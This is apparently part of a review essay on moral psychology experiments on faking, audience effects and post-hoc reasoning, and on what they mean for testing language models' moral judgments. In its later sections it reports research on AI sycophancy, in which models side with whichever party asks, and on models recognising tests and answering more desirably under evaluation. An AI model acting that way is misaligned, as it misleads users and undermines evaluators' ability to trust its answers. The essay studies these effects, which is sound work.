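Using human graders removes the risk that an LLM judge will favor explanations like its own. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. An undergraduate had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The participants weren't told that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed.

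One pair concerned a man who holds a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student and GPT-4 both said it was wrong. The student wrote that "he hurt an innocent man", while GPT-4 called the act "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy".

For each of ten qualities, participants chose the better passage or said they had no preference. Across ten pairs, the typical participant chose GPT-4's passage as the more intelligent three more times than they chose the student's. The margin was two for rationality and agreement, and one for virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. Ratings of compassion did not differ significantly.

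The researchers chose the best student passages but used GPT-4's first replies, so the selection favoured the students. But students answering a few questions for a study may not have tried very hard. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324, even though the researchers had asked it to be brief.

When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants correctly identified the computer's passage more than half the time. When asked how they could tell, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. If people can recognise GPT-4 by its style, that style may also have influenced their ratings. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), gives this explanation in its title.

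*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used much older GPT-3.5 models and harder dilemmas. Participants agreed more with the models than with other people only on "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. They agreed more with other people about matters with no moral stakes. They also agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whether or not an AI had written them.

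However, Garcia and colleagues' measure of agreement averages participants' agreement with the verdict and their agreement with the justification. In the personal dilemmas, the newer of the two models was less willing than people to endorse harming one person to save several, and participants may simply have liked its verdicts.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 make the older model's answers look more human by shortening them and adding typos. People showed no preference for these versions of the AI's answers on personal dilemmas. But they had shown no statistically significant preference for the older model's original answers either, so this result doesn't show that style had produced the preference for the AI. In the original sets, length and typos didn't predict agreement, although they did affect who people thought had written an answer.

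Comparing a model with a professional is a harder test. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and no less nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be cautious about such studies because the column's questions are so difficult.

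### Why people may prefer an inaccurate explanation

None of these raters could check whether an explanation accurately described how the model reached its verdict. For example, they could judge whether robbing someone violates a right to safety, but not whether that consideration affected GPT-4's verdict.

An accurate explanation might even have done worse. Suppose GPT-4 had called the robbery wrong mainly because the words "gunpoint" and "drugs" appear so often alongside condemnation in its training text. An explanation that gave this reason would be more accurate than one about personal autonomy, but few people would call its author virtuous or trustworthy. The MoReBench criteria wouldn't reward it either, since they cover moral considerations rather than how the model works.

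Preference training makes the ratings even harder to interpret, because it rewards a model for producing text that raters like. When a new group of raters likes the model's explanations, this partly confirms that the training worked, but it is weak evidence of anything the training didn't reward.

### What a perfect grader could establish

Two models could write the same justification, word for word, for saying that a doctor should tell a patient the truth. One might have reached its verdict because the patient had asked to know, while the other says "tell the truth" in every story about a doctor. A grader who sees only the justification has to give both the same mark. More accurate judges and better rubrics would make that mark fairer for the text, but they wouldn't help the grader distinguish the two models.

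At best, a high mark supports the claim that a model can make moral arguments. A low mark can be more informative if the model gets the facts of the case wrong or argues against its own verdict, because these are errors whatever process produced the text.

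## Faking, role-play and pleasing an audience

People taking the Defining Issues Test say which considerations matter most to them. Someone who wants to look principled could pick whatever they think a principled person would pick, and the score would not show it. Questionnaire designers call this tendency to give flattering answers social desirability. It is a problem in any survey, but here it also bears on Kohlberg's theory, because if people can appear more mature whenever they want to, their ordinary scores may not measure maturity either. From the 1970s onwards, psychologists tested how easily people can do this, first by asking them to fake and later by giving them an audience.

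### Trying to score high

*The influence of political ideology on DIT scores* (Bernardi, Bean and Massey, 2004) describes an early experiment of this kind, run by McGeorge in 1975. Three groups took the test twice. One followed the ordinary instructions both times, while the others followed them once and faked once, trying to look either good or bad. People trying to look bad scored significantly lower, whether they faked first or second, while those trying to look good scored about the same as they did under the ordinary instructions.

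Rest counted this in favour of his test. According to Kohlberg's theory, people can see what is wrong with the stages they have left behind, but they can't recognise the merits of a stage they have not reached. They should therefore be able to fake a lower stage but not a higher one. Similarly, Hau found in *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test* that Chinese junior high school pupils could not raise their scores when asked to answer as someone with high principles of justice.

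But in 1976 Yussen asked people to answer as an "average philosopher" would, and their scores went up. Rest replied that they had probably chosen items because the abstract wording sounded like philosophy, without understanding why those considerations were better. He expected a closer look to show that they had also picked more of the test's meaningless items.

That is plausible, but Kunka points out that it is hard to reconcile with Rest's explanation of McGeorge's result. Rest's 1973 study found that people preferred advanced arguments they could not restate. If people are drawn to such arguments without understanding them, it is odd that they don't choose more of them when trying to look good.

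Nicholas Emler and his colleagues had another explanation. A conservative who tries to look good will choose what conservatives think is good, which may well be a Stage 4 item about upholding the law. The score stays the same because this person disagrees with how the test ranks the answers, even if they understand all of them.

An experiment with a different questionnaire fits this account. Robert Hogan's Survey of Ethical Attitudes gives higher scores to people with more conservative views. In 1979 Meehan, Woll and Abbott asked 25 people to answer it in a way that would make a favourable impression, without saying on whom. Twelve raised their scores, eight lowered them and five did neither. When people imagined applying for a job with a conservative or a liberal organisation, their scores consistently shifted towards that organisation's views.

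### Answering as a radical

In 1983, Emler, Renwick and Malone had people who called themselves left-wing, moderate or right-wing take the Defining Issues Test twice, answering once as themselves and once as either an extreme conservative or a radical.

If conservatives score low because they have not developed far enough to grasp postconventional arguments, they should be bad at imitating a radical, while left-wing people should have no trouble imitating a conservative. If the difference is political, each side should be able to imitate the other. When people answered as themselves, the left-wing group scored highest on postconventional items and the right-wing group scored highest on Stage 4. All three groups reached the same postconventional level when answering as a radical, and fell to the same lower level when answering as a conservative.

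So right-wing people could identify the postconventional items when they had a reason to. Emler and colleagues concluded that they normally choose not to select these items.

The obvious objection is that people can copy a pattern of answers without understanding it, just as they can imitate a French accent without speaking French. Thornton and Thornton, who defended Kohlberg's theory, suggested in 1983 that the conservatives had imitated radicals by following superficial cues, such as vague and fancy wording or a hint of disrespect for the social order.

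This is a good objection, and Kunka accepts that the 1983 study can't rule it out, but he adds that it applies to liberals too. If a conservative can produce a high score from a stereotype of radicals, a liberal can produce one from habits picked up among other liberals, without understanding the items any better. The scoring can't distinguish either of them from someone who has worked out the principle. If real understanding had to include seeing that postconventional arguments are superior, anyone who disagreed with Kohlberg would count as not having understood him.

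Later role-play studies mostly supported Emler. *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* tested the idea again with 75 politically active young adults in a different political culture. It interprets the results as supporting Emler, but notes that telling moral arguments apart is different from understanding them.

Accounting researchers Fisher and Sweeney also found the effect twice, first with 112 accounting students and then with 137. The students' P scores rose when they answered as an extreme liberal and fell when they answered as an extreme conservative.

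Fisher and Sweeney's third experiment, in *Morality vs. ideology* (2002), is more interesting because nobody had to play a part. It compared separate groups of students, so nobody could be influenced by remembering their first answers. According to Bernardi and colleagues, there were 221 students, some of whom had the ordinary instructions while the rest had to "identify the statements designed to represent the highest level of moral judgment". Liberals scored well above moderates and conservatives under the ordinary instructions, but the three political groups had practically the same average under the new ones.

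Conservatives scored higher with the new instructions than with the old, whereas McGeorge's participants had failed to raise their scores. The wording may explain the difference. McGeorge's participants had to give the best moral judgment they could, by their own standards. With the phrase "designed to represent", students had to judge what the people who wrote the test think is best, and conservative students apparently had a fair idea of that. Liberals scored somewhat lower with the new instructions, although the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. If the drop is real, some of liberals' usual lead comes from liking certain statements, since they were less inclined to pick those statements when asked which ones ranked highest.

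### A failed replication

Bernardi and colleagues didn't believe these results and objected to how Fisher and Sweeney had sorted students by politics. On their seven-point scale, 1 to 3 counted as liberal, 5 to 7 as conservative, and only 4 as moderate. When 569 students rated themselves on both this scale and a nine-point scale divided into equal thirds, 31% fell into different groups on the two scales.

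They then repeated the role-play with 115 students, using a three-story version of the test and their nine-point scale. Scores did not change significantly when moderates and conservatives answered as an extreme liberal, or when liberals and moderates answered as an extreme conservative.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the seven-point scale produced the earlier findings, but their own data count against this. They also sorted their students using Fisher and Sweeney's narrow definition of a moderate, which should have brought the effect back if the sorting were responsible, and they still found none. How researchers label a student also can't easily explain why that student's score changes when the instructions change.

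Something else must account for the difference. Their students were freshmen and sophomores, while Fisher and Sweeney's were juniors and seniors. The younger students averaged only 27.4, close to what random ranking would give on the full test, so many of them may not have been telling the items apart. Only about 22 of the 115 were liberals, split between two roles, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

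Age could also reconcile Hau's result with Emler's. A 13-year-old may be unable to recognise the postconventional items, while an educated adult can recognise them but may not prefer them. If so, Rest was right that recognising these items takes development. But among adults who can all recognise them, differences in score would largely reflect their preferences.

### Expecting to explain the answers

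Role-play is somewhat artificial, since people rarely answer moral questions while pretending to be someone else. But they often answer with a particular listener in mind, and Kunka designed his experiment to test whether this alone would change their scores.

He tested 135 undergraduates at a Jesuit university in Chicago, most of them Catholic, and used a questionnaire about social attitudes to sort them into conservatives, moderates and liberals. They then answered questions about three stories from the Defining Issues Test: one about a doctor asked to end a patient's life, one about an escaped prisoner and one about a student takeover of a university building. A third of the students answered anonymously. The others were not asked to fake or to impress anyone, but they learned beforehand that they would have to justify their answers to an instructor whose views on social issues were either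 consistently conservative or consistently liberal.

The table gives each group's average P score, converted from the points that Kunka reports. There were 15 people in each group.

| Students | Anonymous | Conservative instructor | Liberal instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 26.9 | 38.7 | 46.2 |
| Moderates | 39.8 | 41.3 | 40.4 |
| Liberals | 44.7 | 45.3 | 43.1 |

Conservatives who expected a conservative instructor scored 11.8 points higher than anonymous conservatives, and those who expected a liberal one scored 19.3 points higher. The second gap is about as large as the one between junior high school and college students in data that Rest published in 1979, but a student can't gain several years of moral development by reading a paragraph of instructions.

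Most of the students seem not to have noticed the effect. Of the 90 who expected an instructor, only 12 said afterwards that this had shifted their answers, and only three of those named the direction in which their group had moved. Kunka thinks most of them were sincere. He follows the psychologist R. Glen Hass in holding that a person's attitude covers a range of acceptable positions and that an audience affects which part of the range they express, so the score can change without anyone lying.

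A preference for lofty language doesn't explain the increase very well either, because students who expected an instructor did not pick significantly more of the items that sound lofty but mean nothing. Rest had wanted this check on Yussen's participants, but it is weak here because the short form contains only two such items.

The conservatives' behaviour is harder to explain. Their scores rose for the conservative instructor too, so they weren't simply agreeing with the instructor. Kunka believes they were moving towards the middle, where a position is easier to defend. On a separate questionnaire about the issues in the stories, both conservatives and liberals gave more moderate opinions when they expected to explain themselves. But the liberals' P scores didn't change, and Kunka suggests this is because they were fairly moderate already.

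Perhaps the conservatives thought harder. This would favor Kohlberg's side, since careful thought might bring out an understanding that people don't normally use. Kunka replies that moderates and liberals should then have improved too, and that they had plenty of room to improve. He also asked everyone to write down their thoughts before answering, and rated how many considerations each person took into account and how well they connected them. Students who expected an instructor did no better on this measure. But the measure was also unrelated to the P score among the anonymous students, so it may have missed the kind of thinking that raises P scores.

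Chance may explain part of the shift. Eight of the nine averages in the table lie between 38 and 47, and only the anonymous conservatives fall outside that range. Kunka did not test anyone before the experiment, so both increases are measured against those 15 people. If they happened to be unusually low scorers, both increases are overstated. The results were statistically significant, the larger one strongly so, and other studies also find low scores among conservatives. But a larger experiment would be needed to confirm the size of the shift.

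To test social desirability more directly, Kunka gave the students a 40-item scale that measures concern with making a good impression. If people shift their answers to impress others, those who care most about impressions should shift furthest. Scores on the scale did not correlate significantly with how moderate the students' stated opinions were (0.11 for conservatives and 0.00 for liberals). He didn't report the same comparison for P scores. It seems that most people adjust to an audience, not just those who care most about making a good impression, so researchers can't remove the problem by screening out respondents who score high on such a scale.

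He also raises a problem for Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview. If people answer differently when they merely expect to explain their answers to someone, the interview's face-to-face questioning may change their answers more.

### Emler against Rest

Emler and his colleagues argued that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing". On this view, a person ranking considerations on a test is telling others what sort of person they are, as they might with a bumper sticker. Hogan thought this was true of all such tests, including his own, and saw nothing dishonest in it, since people present themselves differently to different listeners every day.

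Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) took Rest's side in *What does the DIT measure?*, a reply to a later study by Emler's group. They agreed that changing how people approach the test changes their scores, but said that this "provides no direct evidence on the validity of the DIT".

An actor can answer a depression questionnaire as a depressed person would, but doctors don't conclude that the questionnaire fails to detect depression in patients who answer honestly. A test taken under special instructions is in some ways a different test. To find out what the ordinary version measures, researchers have to check what scores on it predict.

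But Rest had used McGeorge's experiment as evidence that the test was valid. If people's failure to fake high scores supports the test, their success must count against it, at least a little. The reply also works better against role-play than against Kunka's experiment, in which people gave their own views and merely expected to discuss them. Many real uses of the test are more like Kunka's experiment than an anonymous survey. For instance, a student who takes it at the end of an ethics course knows what the teacher hopes to see.

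In *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) tried to settle the matter without altering the instructions, as Thoma and colleagues recommend. They collected complete answers from 96 members of two churches in the same Minnesota neighbourhood, one with a liberal reputation and one with a conservative one. They measured religious ideology, political identity and moral judgment separately, then used all three to predict opinions on issues such as abortion, free speech and the rights of the accused. The combined measures correlated with those opinions at 0.79, accounting for about 62% of the variation. Narvaez and colleagues argue that moral judgment and ideology influence each other as people grow up, and that neither reduces to the other.

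The weak point is again the measure of politics, a single question asking people to place themselves between liberal and conservative. Many of Kunka's students didn't describe their own politics very accurately. Their answers to a similar question had almost no correlation with their P scores, but a longer questionnaire about specific social attitudes correlated with the same scores at −0.43.

Kunka also found political content in the items themselves. He rewrote them as plain statements and asked the students whether they agreed. For about half of the items, agreement with the statement was significantly related to how important the student had rated the original consideration. The correlation was 0.84 for the item about whether only God should decide when a life ends. People will naturally rate that consideration according to whether they believe it, so the rating is hardly different from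 an opinion. Other items, such as one about the public good, showed no such relationship.

Neither side is entirely right. "One and the same thing" is too strong, because political identity doesn't explain why the Chinese pupils could not fake high scores, or why scores rise with age among people whose politics have not changed. But an educated adult's score depends partly on who they think is asking, so anyone who reports such a score should say what the respondent knew about the audience.

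### A model has no private answer

All of these experiments need a baseline. McGeorge compared fake answers with ordinary ones, and Kunka compared students who expected an instructor with students who answered anonymously. The ordinary or anonymous answer serves as the baseline because it is the closest a researcher can get to what the person really thinks.

Researchers can easily create the other conditions with a language model, but the baseline is hard to find. Preference training has already adjusted a chatbot towards answers that raters liked. Even if a researcher gives it the Defining Issues Test with no role and no hint about the user, as Han and Chua did, the score still reflects those raters' preferences. A bare prompt is therefore not equivalent to Kunka's anonymous condition.

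Faking means departing from a sincere answer, and it is not clear that a model has one. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, lacks the style that preference training adds, but testing one does not reveal a sincere answer, because it continues whatever text it receives. Its response to the Heinz dilemma will tend to sound like a sermon if the dilemma appears in a sermon, or like a forum quarrel if it appears in one.

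The comparison is still useful for finding out which habits the later training added. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that chatbots favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question asked about the opposite action. They concluded that these biases probably came from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. A tester who took such a chatbot's answers as its considered moral view would be partly measuring a habit of saying no.

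### Users and roles

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is the closest thing in models to what Kunka studied, and the simplest way to detect it is to present the model with the same dispute from each side.

In *ELEPHANT*, a 2025 study of 11 models, Myra Cheng and colleagues presented moral conflicts between two people, with the user speaking first as one party and then as the other. In 48% of cases, the models sided with whoever was asking, telling each party, including the one at fault, that they had done nothing wrong.

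This is worse than what the students did, because these verdicts changed with the user, while Kunka's conservative students moved in the same direction for both instructors. The reasons given in each conversation may have been sensible, and a grader who saw only one conversation would have had no reason to object.

Preference training is an obvious possible cause of models agreeing with users, since raters may favour answers that agree with them, but it can't be the only one. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions from users who had first described themselves and their views. Larger models were more likely to give the answer that such a user would prefer, and even models without preference training showed this tendency. In ordinary writing, people tend to appear alongside others who share their views, so a model may learn to agree just from being trained to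 predict text.

Following the user isn't always wrong. A doctor explains a decision differently to a child and to a colleague, which isn't insincere if the decision is the same. The user's opinion can also be a reason to think again, as a friend's disagreement can be. But if two similar users have opposite opinions about whether the act was right, their opinions are equally good evidence, so a model that gives way fully to each of them isn't weighing evidence.

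Models can also answer in a political role, as Emler asked people to do. For *Moral Mimicry*, published in 2023, Gabriel Simmons told several older models to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and measured the moral vocabulary in the reasons they gave. That vocabulary shifted roughly as one would expect from research on American liberals and conservatives. In the study by Kasat and colleagues, asking models to answer as a philosopher, as Yussen asked people to do, raised their average stage slightly.

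The argument about people was over whether imitating a radical showed understanding. The question was worth arguing about because adults might well have failed at the imitation, as the Chinese pupils failed to fake high scores. Success at the same task reveals much less about a model, since a model learns in pretraining to imitate writers of every kind. The Thorntons' objection therefore applies with more force to models than to Emler's participants. So does Kunka's answer, because if a model can produce the conservative's reasons from a stereotype, it may be producing its usual reasons from one too.

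### When the prompt looks like a test

The text of a prompt can reveal to a model that it is being tested. In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (2024), Salecha and colleagues varied how many questions from a personality questionnaire they gave a model at once. Twenty questions in a row are easier to recognize as a questionnaire than one. As the number increased, the models described themselves in more desirable terms, for example as more outgoing and less anxious. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 standard deviations, measured against the normal spread among people. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it, so a habit of agreeing with statements does not fully explain it.

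That test measured personality, and moral questions may not produce a shift of the same size. But the Defining Issues Test is at least as easy to recognize as a test, because few users send a chatbot a story with a numbered list of items to rate and rank.

Models can also detect subtler signs that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Models that can tell the difference when asked don't necessarily answer differently because of it, but their ability to do so means a researcher can't assume a model will treat a moral questionnaire like an ordinary request for advice.

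Kunka's students could say whether they had felt any pressure, even if their reports were poor. Researchers can ask a model whether it adjusted its answer for the test, but its reply is another answer from a system trained to give answers people like.

### Borrowing the designs

The human experiments are still useful as designs. Researchers can keep the case fixed, vary who is asking or the model's role, and see what changes. They can do this far more thoroughly than Kunka could, because the same model can answer under every condition with no memory of the others, while he had to compare different people and hope that the groups were alike.

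A hypothetical model might have a P score of 62 with a bare prompt, 48 when the user mentions being a conservative, 66 when the user mentions being a liberal, and 70 when the prompt says that this is a test of moral maturity. Publishing only the 62 would hide a spread of 22 points, slightly more than the gap between junior high school and college students in Rest's 1979 data. None of the four is the true score. To compare two models, a reader would need to know whether the gap between them is larger than the gaps each one shows across audiences, so the report has to list each score with its condition.

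Fisher and Sweeney's third experiment would be particularly worth repeating with a language model. Researchers could give the model the ordinary instructions, then ask it in a fresh conversation to pick the statements designed to represent the highest level. If the score rose from 62 to 90, the model could have identified the postconventional items the first time, and the 62 would reflect how it ranks considerations by default. If the score stayed near 62, poor recognition of those items would be a more likely explanation. People who read a chatbot's score as a level of moral development don't distinguish between its ability to recognize postconventional items and its default ranking.

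McGeorge's reasoning doesn't apply to language models. He could learn something from people's failure to fake high scores because a real limit might have stopped them. A model that has read the theory, the scoring system and many of the items can probably raise or lower its score on request. If it failed to raise its score, the likely reasons would be that it had misunderstood the instruction or was already close to the top.

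Researchers can also make the test less obvious by placing the moral question inside an ordinary task. For example, a user might ask for help with a letter to a landlord and mention in passing a lie it would contain. Researchers could then have a second user write as the landlord to see whether the model's view of the lie depends on who would benefit from it. An ordinary task doesn't look like a questionnaire and is much less likely to prompt wise-sounding answers. But preference training still affects the letter as much as it would affect answers to a questionnaire.

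## Reasons invented after the verdict

People who answer honestly and have nobody to impress can still be wrong about why they reached a verdict. Psychologists have tested this by secretly influencing people's answers, or changing them afterward, and then asking people to explain those answers.

### Explaining a choice of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier evidence of this kind and added their own experiments. In one, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking silly.

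In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled how often students gave the answers the pairs were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide."

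The experiment shows that the pairs influenced the group and that hardly anyone noticed, but it can't identify which students were mistaken about their reasons. If 10% of students would have given the word without learning the pairs, then about half of the 20% who gave it after learning them would have done so anyway. A student who said she thought of Tide because her mother used it may have been right.

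Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their responses by asking what would plausibly cause them, not by looking back at what happened in their minds. Their best evidence is a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. The table shows how the women's reports correlated with the details' actual effects and with the outsiders' guesses.

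| Quality rated | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about intelligence, probably because everyone knows what is supposed to count as a sign of it. But the outsiders were just as accurate, so the readers didn't need private knowledge of their own minds to be right. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

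Critics later objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of this study found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and few of the judgments they studied were moral. The closest were in experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. The participants insisted that the other people had made no difference, but few would want to admit being influenced in this way.

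Rest used this work to argue against relying on interviews. It is at least as much of a problem for relying on a language model's explanations. A model has learned from an enormous number of human explanations what usually counts as a reason for what, so it is well equipped to guess the cause of its verdict as an outsider would. It could give a plausible cause without any access to the actual one.

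### Moral dumbfounding

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) studied the problem in moral judgment. They interviewed roughly 30 students about stories designed to provoke condemnation but give them little to object to. In the best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

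The interviewer argued with students who disapproved. If they mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed to the siblings' contraception, and if they mentioned emotional damage, the interviewer replied that there was none in the story. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of the students said at first that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and 32% said so by the end. Most of those who objected did not change their minds, even though the interviewer had answered their objections. Haidt says that many people eventually admit they have no explanation but insist that they "just know it's wrong." He and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

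If the danger of birth defects had produced the verdict, removing the danger should have weakened it. When people keep the verdict after losing one reason after another, it seems to rest on something else, which Haidt thinks is a flash of revulsion.

### The social intuitionist model

Haidt used this result to support a general theory, the social intuitionist model. Suppose Ann hears that a doctor lied to a patient. According to the model, her judgment and its effect on her friend Ben would usually develop like this:

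1. Ann has an immediate feeling that the lie was wrong, without being aware of any steps leading to it. This is the intuition.
2. The intuition produces her verdict, "The doctor shouldn't have lied."
3. If she needs to defend the verdict, she looks for reasons that support it, such as the patient's right to know.
4. She gives these reasons to Ben. If they persuade him, it is mostly because they trigger a new intuition in him, for instance by making him imagine being the patient.
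5. Ben may also be swayed just by knowing that Ann disapproves, whatever her reasons.

Ben's reply can then change Ann's intuitions in the same way, which is why Haidt calls the model social. He also allows for two less common routes. Ann might reason her way to a verdict that goes against her first feeling, or she might think about the case from the doctor's side and come to feel differently.

When an interviewer asks Ann why the lie was wrong, she gives the reasons she produced in step 3, after she had already reached her verdict in step 2. Those reasons can still change Ben's mind and, through his reply, her own later judgments. Moral argument therefore isn't pointless under this model, but it is poor evidence of how the person making it reached their verdict.

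### Did the students really have no reasons?

Royzman and colleagues think the dumbfounded students had good reasons for their verdict. The researchers asked 24 students how believable they found parts of the Julie and Mark story. The students largely accepted that the siblings would keep the secret, but tended not to believe that what the siblings did would be harmless. Readers who know something about families may doubt a story's claim that nobody was hurt.

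The interview could have hidden these doubts. When an interviewer keeps repeating that no harm was done, mentioning harm again starts to seem slow or rude. Royzman and colleagues found that they could manoeuvre people into showing all the usual signs of dumbfounding, including saying they had no reasons, even though they still had reasons that the counterarguments had not addressed. The participants later retracted the statement that they had no reasons.

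The interviewer's main argument also assumed that an act is wrong only if it hurts someone. A person who thinks incest is wrong in itself, or that it shows bad character, has no reason to change that judgment when the interviewer rules out harm. After Royzman and colleagues accounted for people's beliefs about harm and about right and wrong, their estimate of how many were truly dumbfounded fell to about zero.

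The original study was a thin basis for such a well-known effect. It appeared as a 29-page departmental report, and *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, notes that it was the only direct evidence. Later researchers found some people who kept a verdict while admitting they had no reason for it, but they were a minority, and their number depended on the story and how the researchers asked.

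So dumbfounding is probably much rarer than the 2000 study suggested. But even when people have reasons, those reasons may not have produced their verdicts. A student may sincerely believe that sex would damage the siblings' relationship but have thought of this only after feeling disgusted. Royzman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's expectations of harm predicted their condemnation, while how easily they felt disgust did not. That counts against Haidt's emphasis on revulsion, but it doesn't settle whether the expectation of harm or the condemnation came first, because people who had already condemned the siblings might then have expected more harm.

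The reply also gives a further reason to doubt people's reports about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave reasons that had probably not influenced them, whereas some of Royzman's participants said they had no reasons when they did.

### Defending the opposite opinion

If a reason supports the opposite of what someone decided, it can't be what led to the decision. Swedish researchers got people to give such reasons. In their first experiment, described in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained the choice while holding the photograph. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called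 this choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

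Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued over another version. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and came off, revealing statements with the opposite meaning. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", but the participant's mark was still beside it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now meant the reverse of what they had intended.

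Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversed answers, usually by saying that they must have misread the question. But 69% of participants left at least one uncorrected. Three raters read the transcripts of these people's arguments without knowing their original answers. By the raters' unanimous judgment, 53% of all participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

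These people seem to have cared about the statements, since the undetected reversals moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal if they had expressed a strong opinion on that statement, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of their most extreme answers. People who said that their moral convictions were strong in general were no more likely than others to notice reversals.

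Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by telling participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their views. Even so, people can reasonably treat a mark in their own handwriting as good evidence of what they think. The participants may have inferred their opinions from the marks on the page and then worked out why someone would hold them, much as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. Researchers can test a language model the same way, by editing a verdict it has already written.

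The experiment shows that people can produce sincere and convincing reasons for a verdict they never reached. It doesn't show that they do this whenever they explain themselves, because people's answers aren't usually changed without their knowledge. The result also doesn't fit Haidt's model perfectly. Hall and colleagues point out that if the original answers came from strong gut feelings, the reversed ones should have felt wrong.

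### Principles people use but can't state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, took more care than earlier researchers to establish what had influenced a verdict before asking people to explain it. They wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one feature. If people consistently judged one story more harshly, that feature must have affected their judgment.

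Many of the stories resemble the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone else dies. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the boxcar's path, so that his body slows it down. Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever that would have saved him. Frank pushes the man with his hands. Dennis diverts the boxcar onto a side track, with the side effect of dropping a man in front of it.

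On a website, 332 people rated how permissible each act was. As the researchers had predicted, people judged harm more severely if someone caused it by acting, by touching the victim or as a means to an end. The differences were statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs. Participants then saw pairs they had rated as predicted, with the two stories side by side, and explained why their ratings differed. The table is based on 526 explanations. The researchers called an explanation sufficient if it named a difference between the stories that could account for the person's ratings.

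| Principle | Example | Sufficient explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing harm is worse than allowing it | Evan is worse than Jeff | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm by physical contact is worse | Frank is worse than Evan | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | Evan is worse than Dennis | 32% | 22% | 17% |

People could usually explain why Evan was worse than Jeff, but not why he was worse than Dennis. Some said they must have clicked the wrong button or assumed facts that weren't in the story. Such claims were nearly twice as common for the second and third principles as for the first, even though some of the same stories appeared in several comparisons, so the researchers think at least some of these people made up an explanation on the spot.

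Many participants worked out that physical contact with the victim had influenced their judgments, then decided that it shouldn't have. One wrote of having been "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man. If participants had consciously applied this contact principle from the start, it would be strange for them to reject it a few minutes later. Cushman and colleagues think it more likely that they judged by intuition and identified the principle afterwards.

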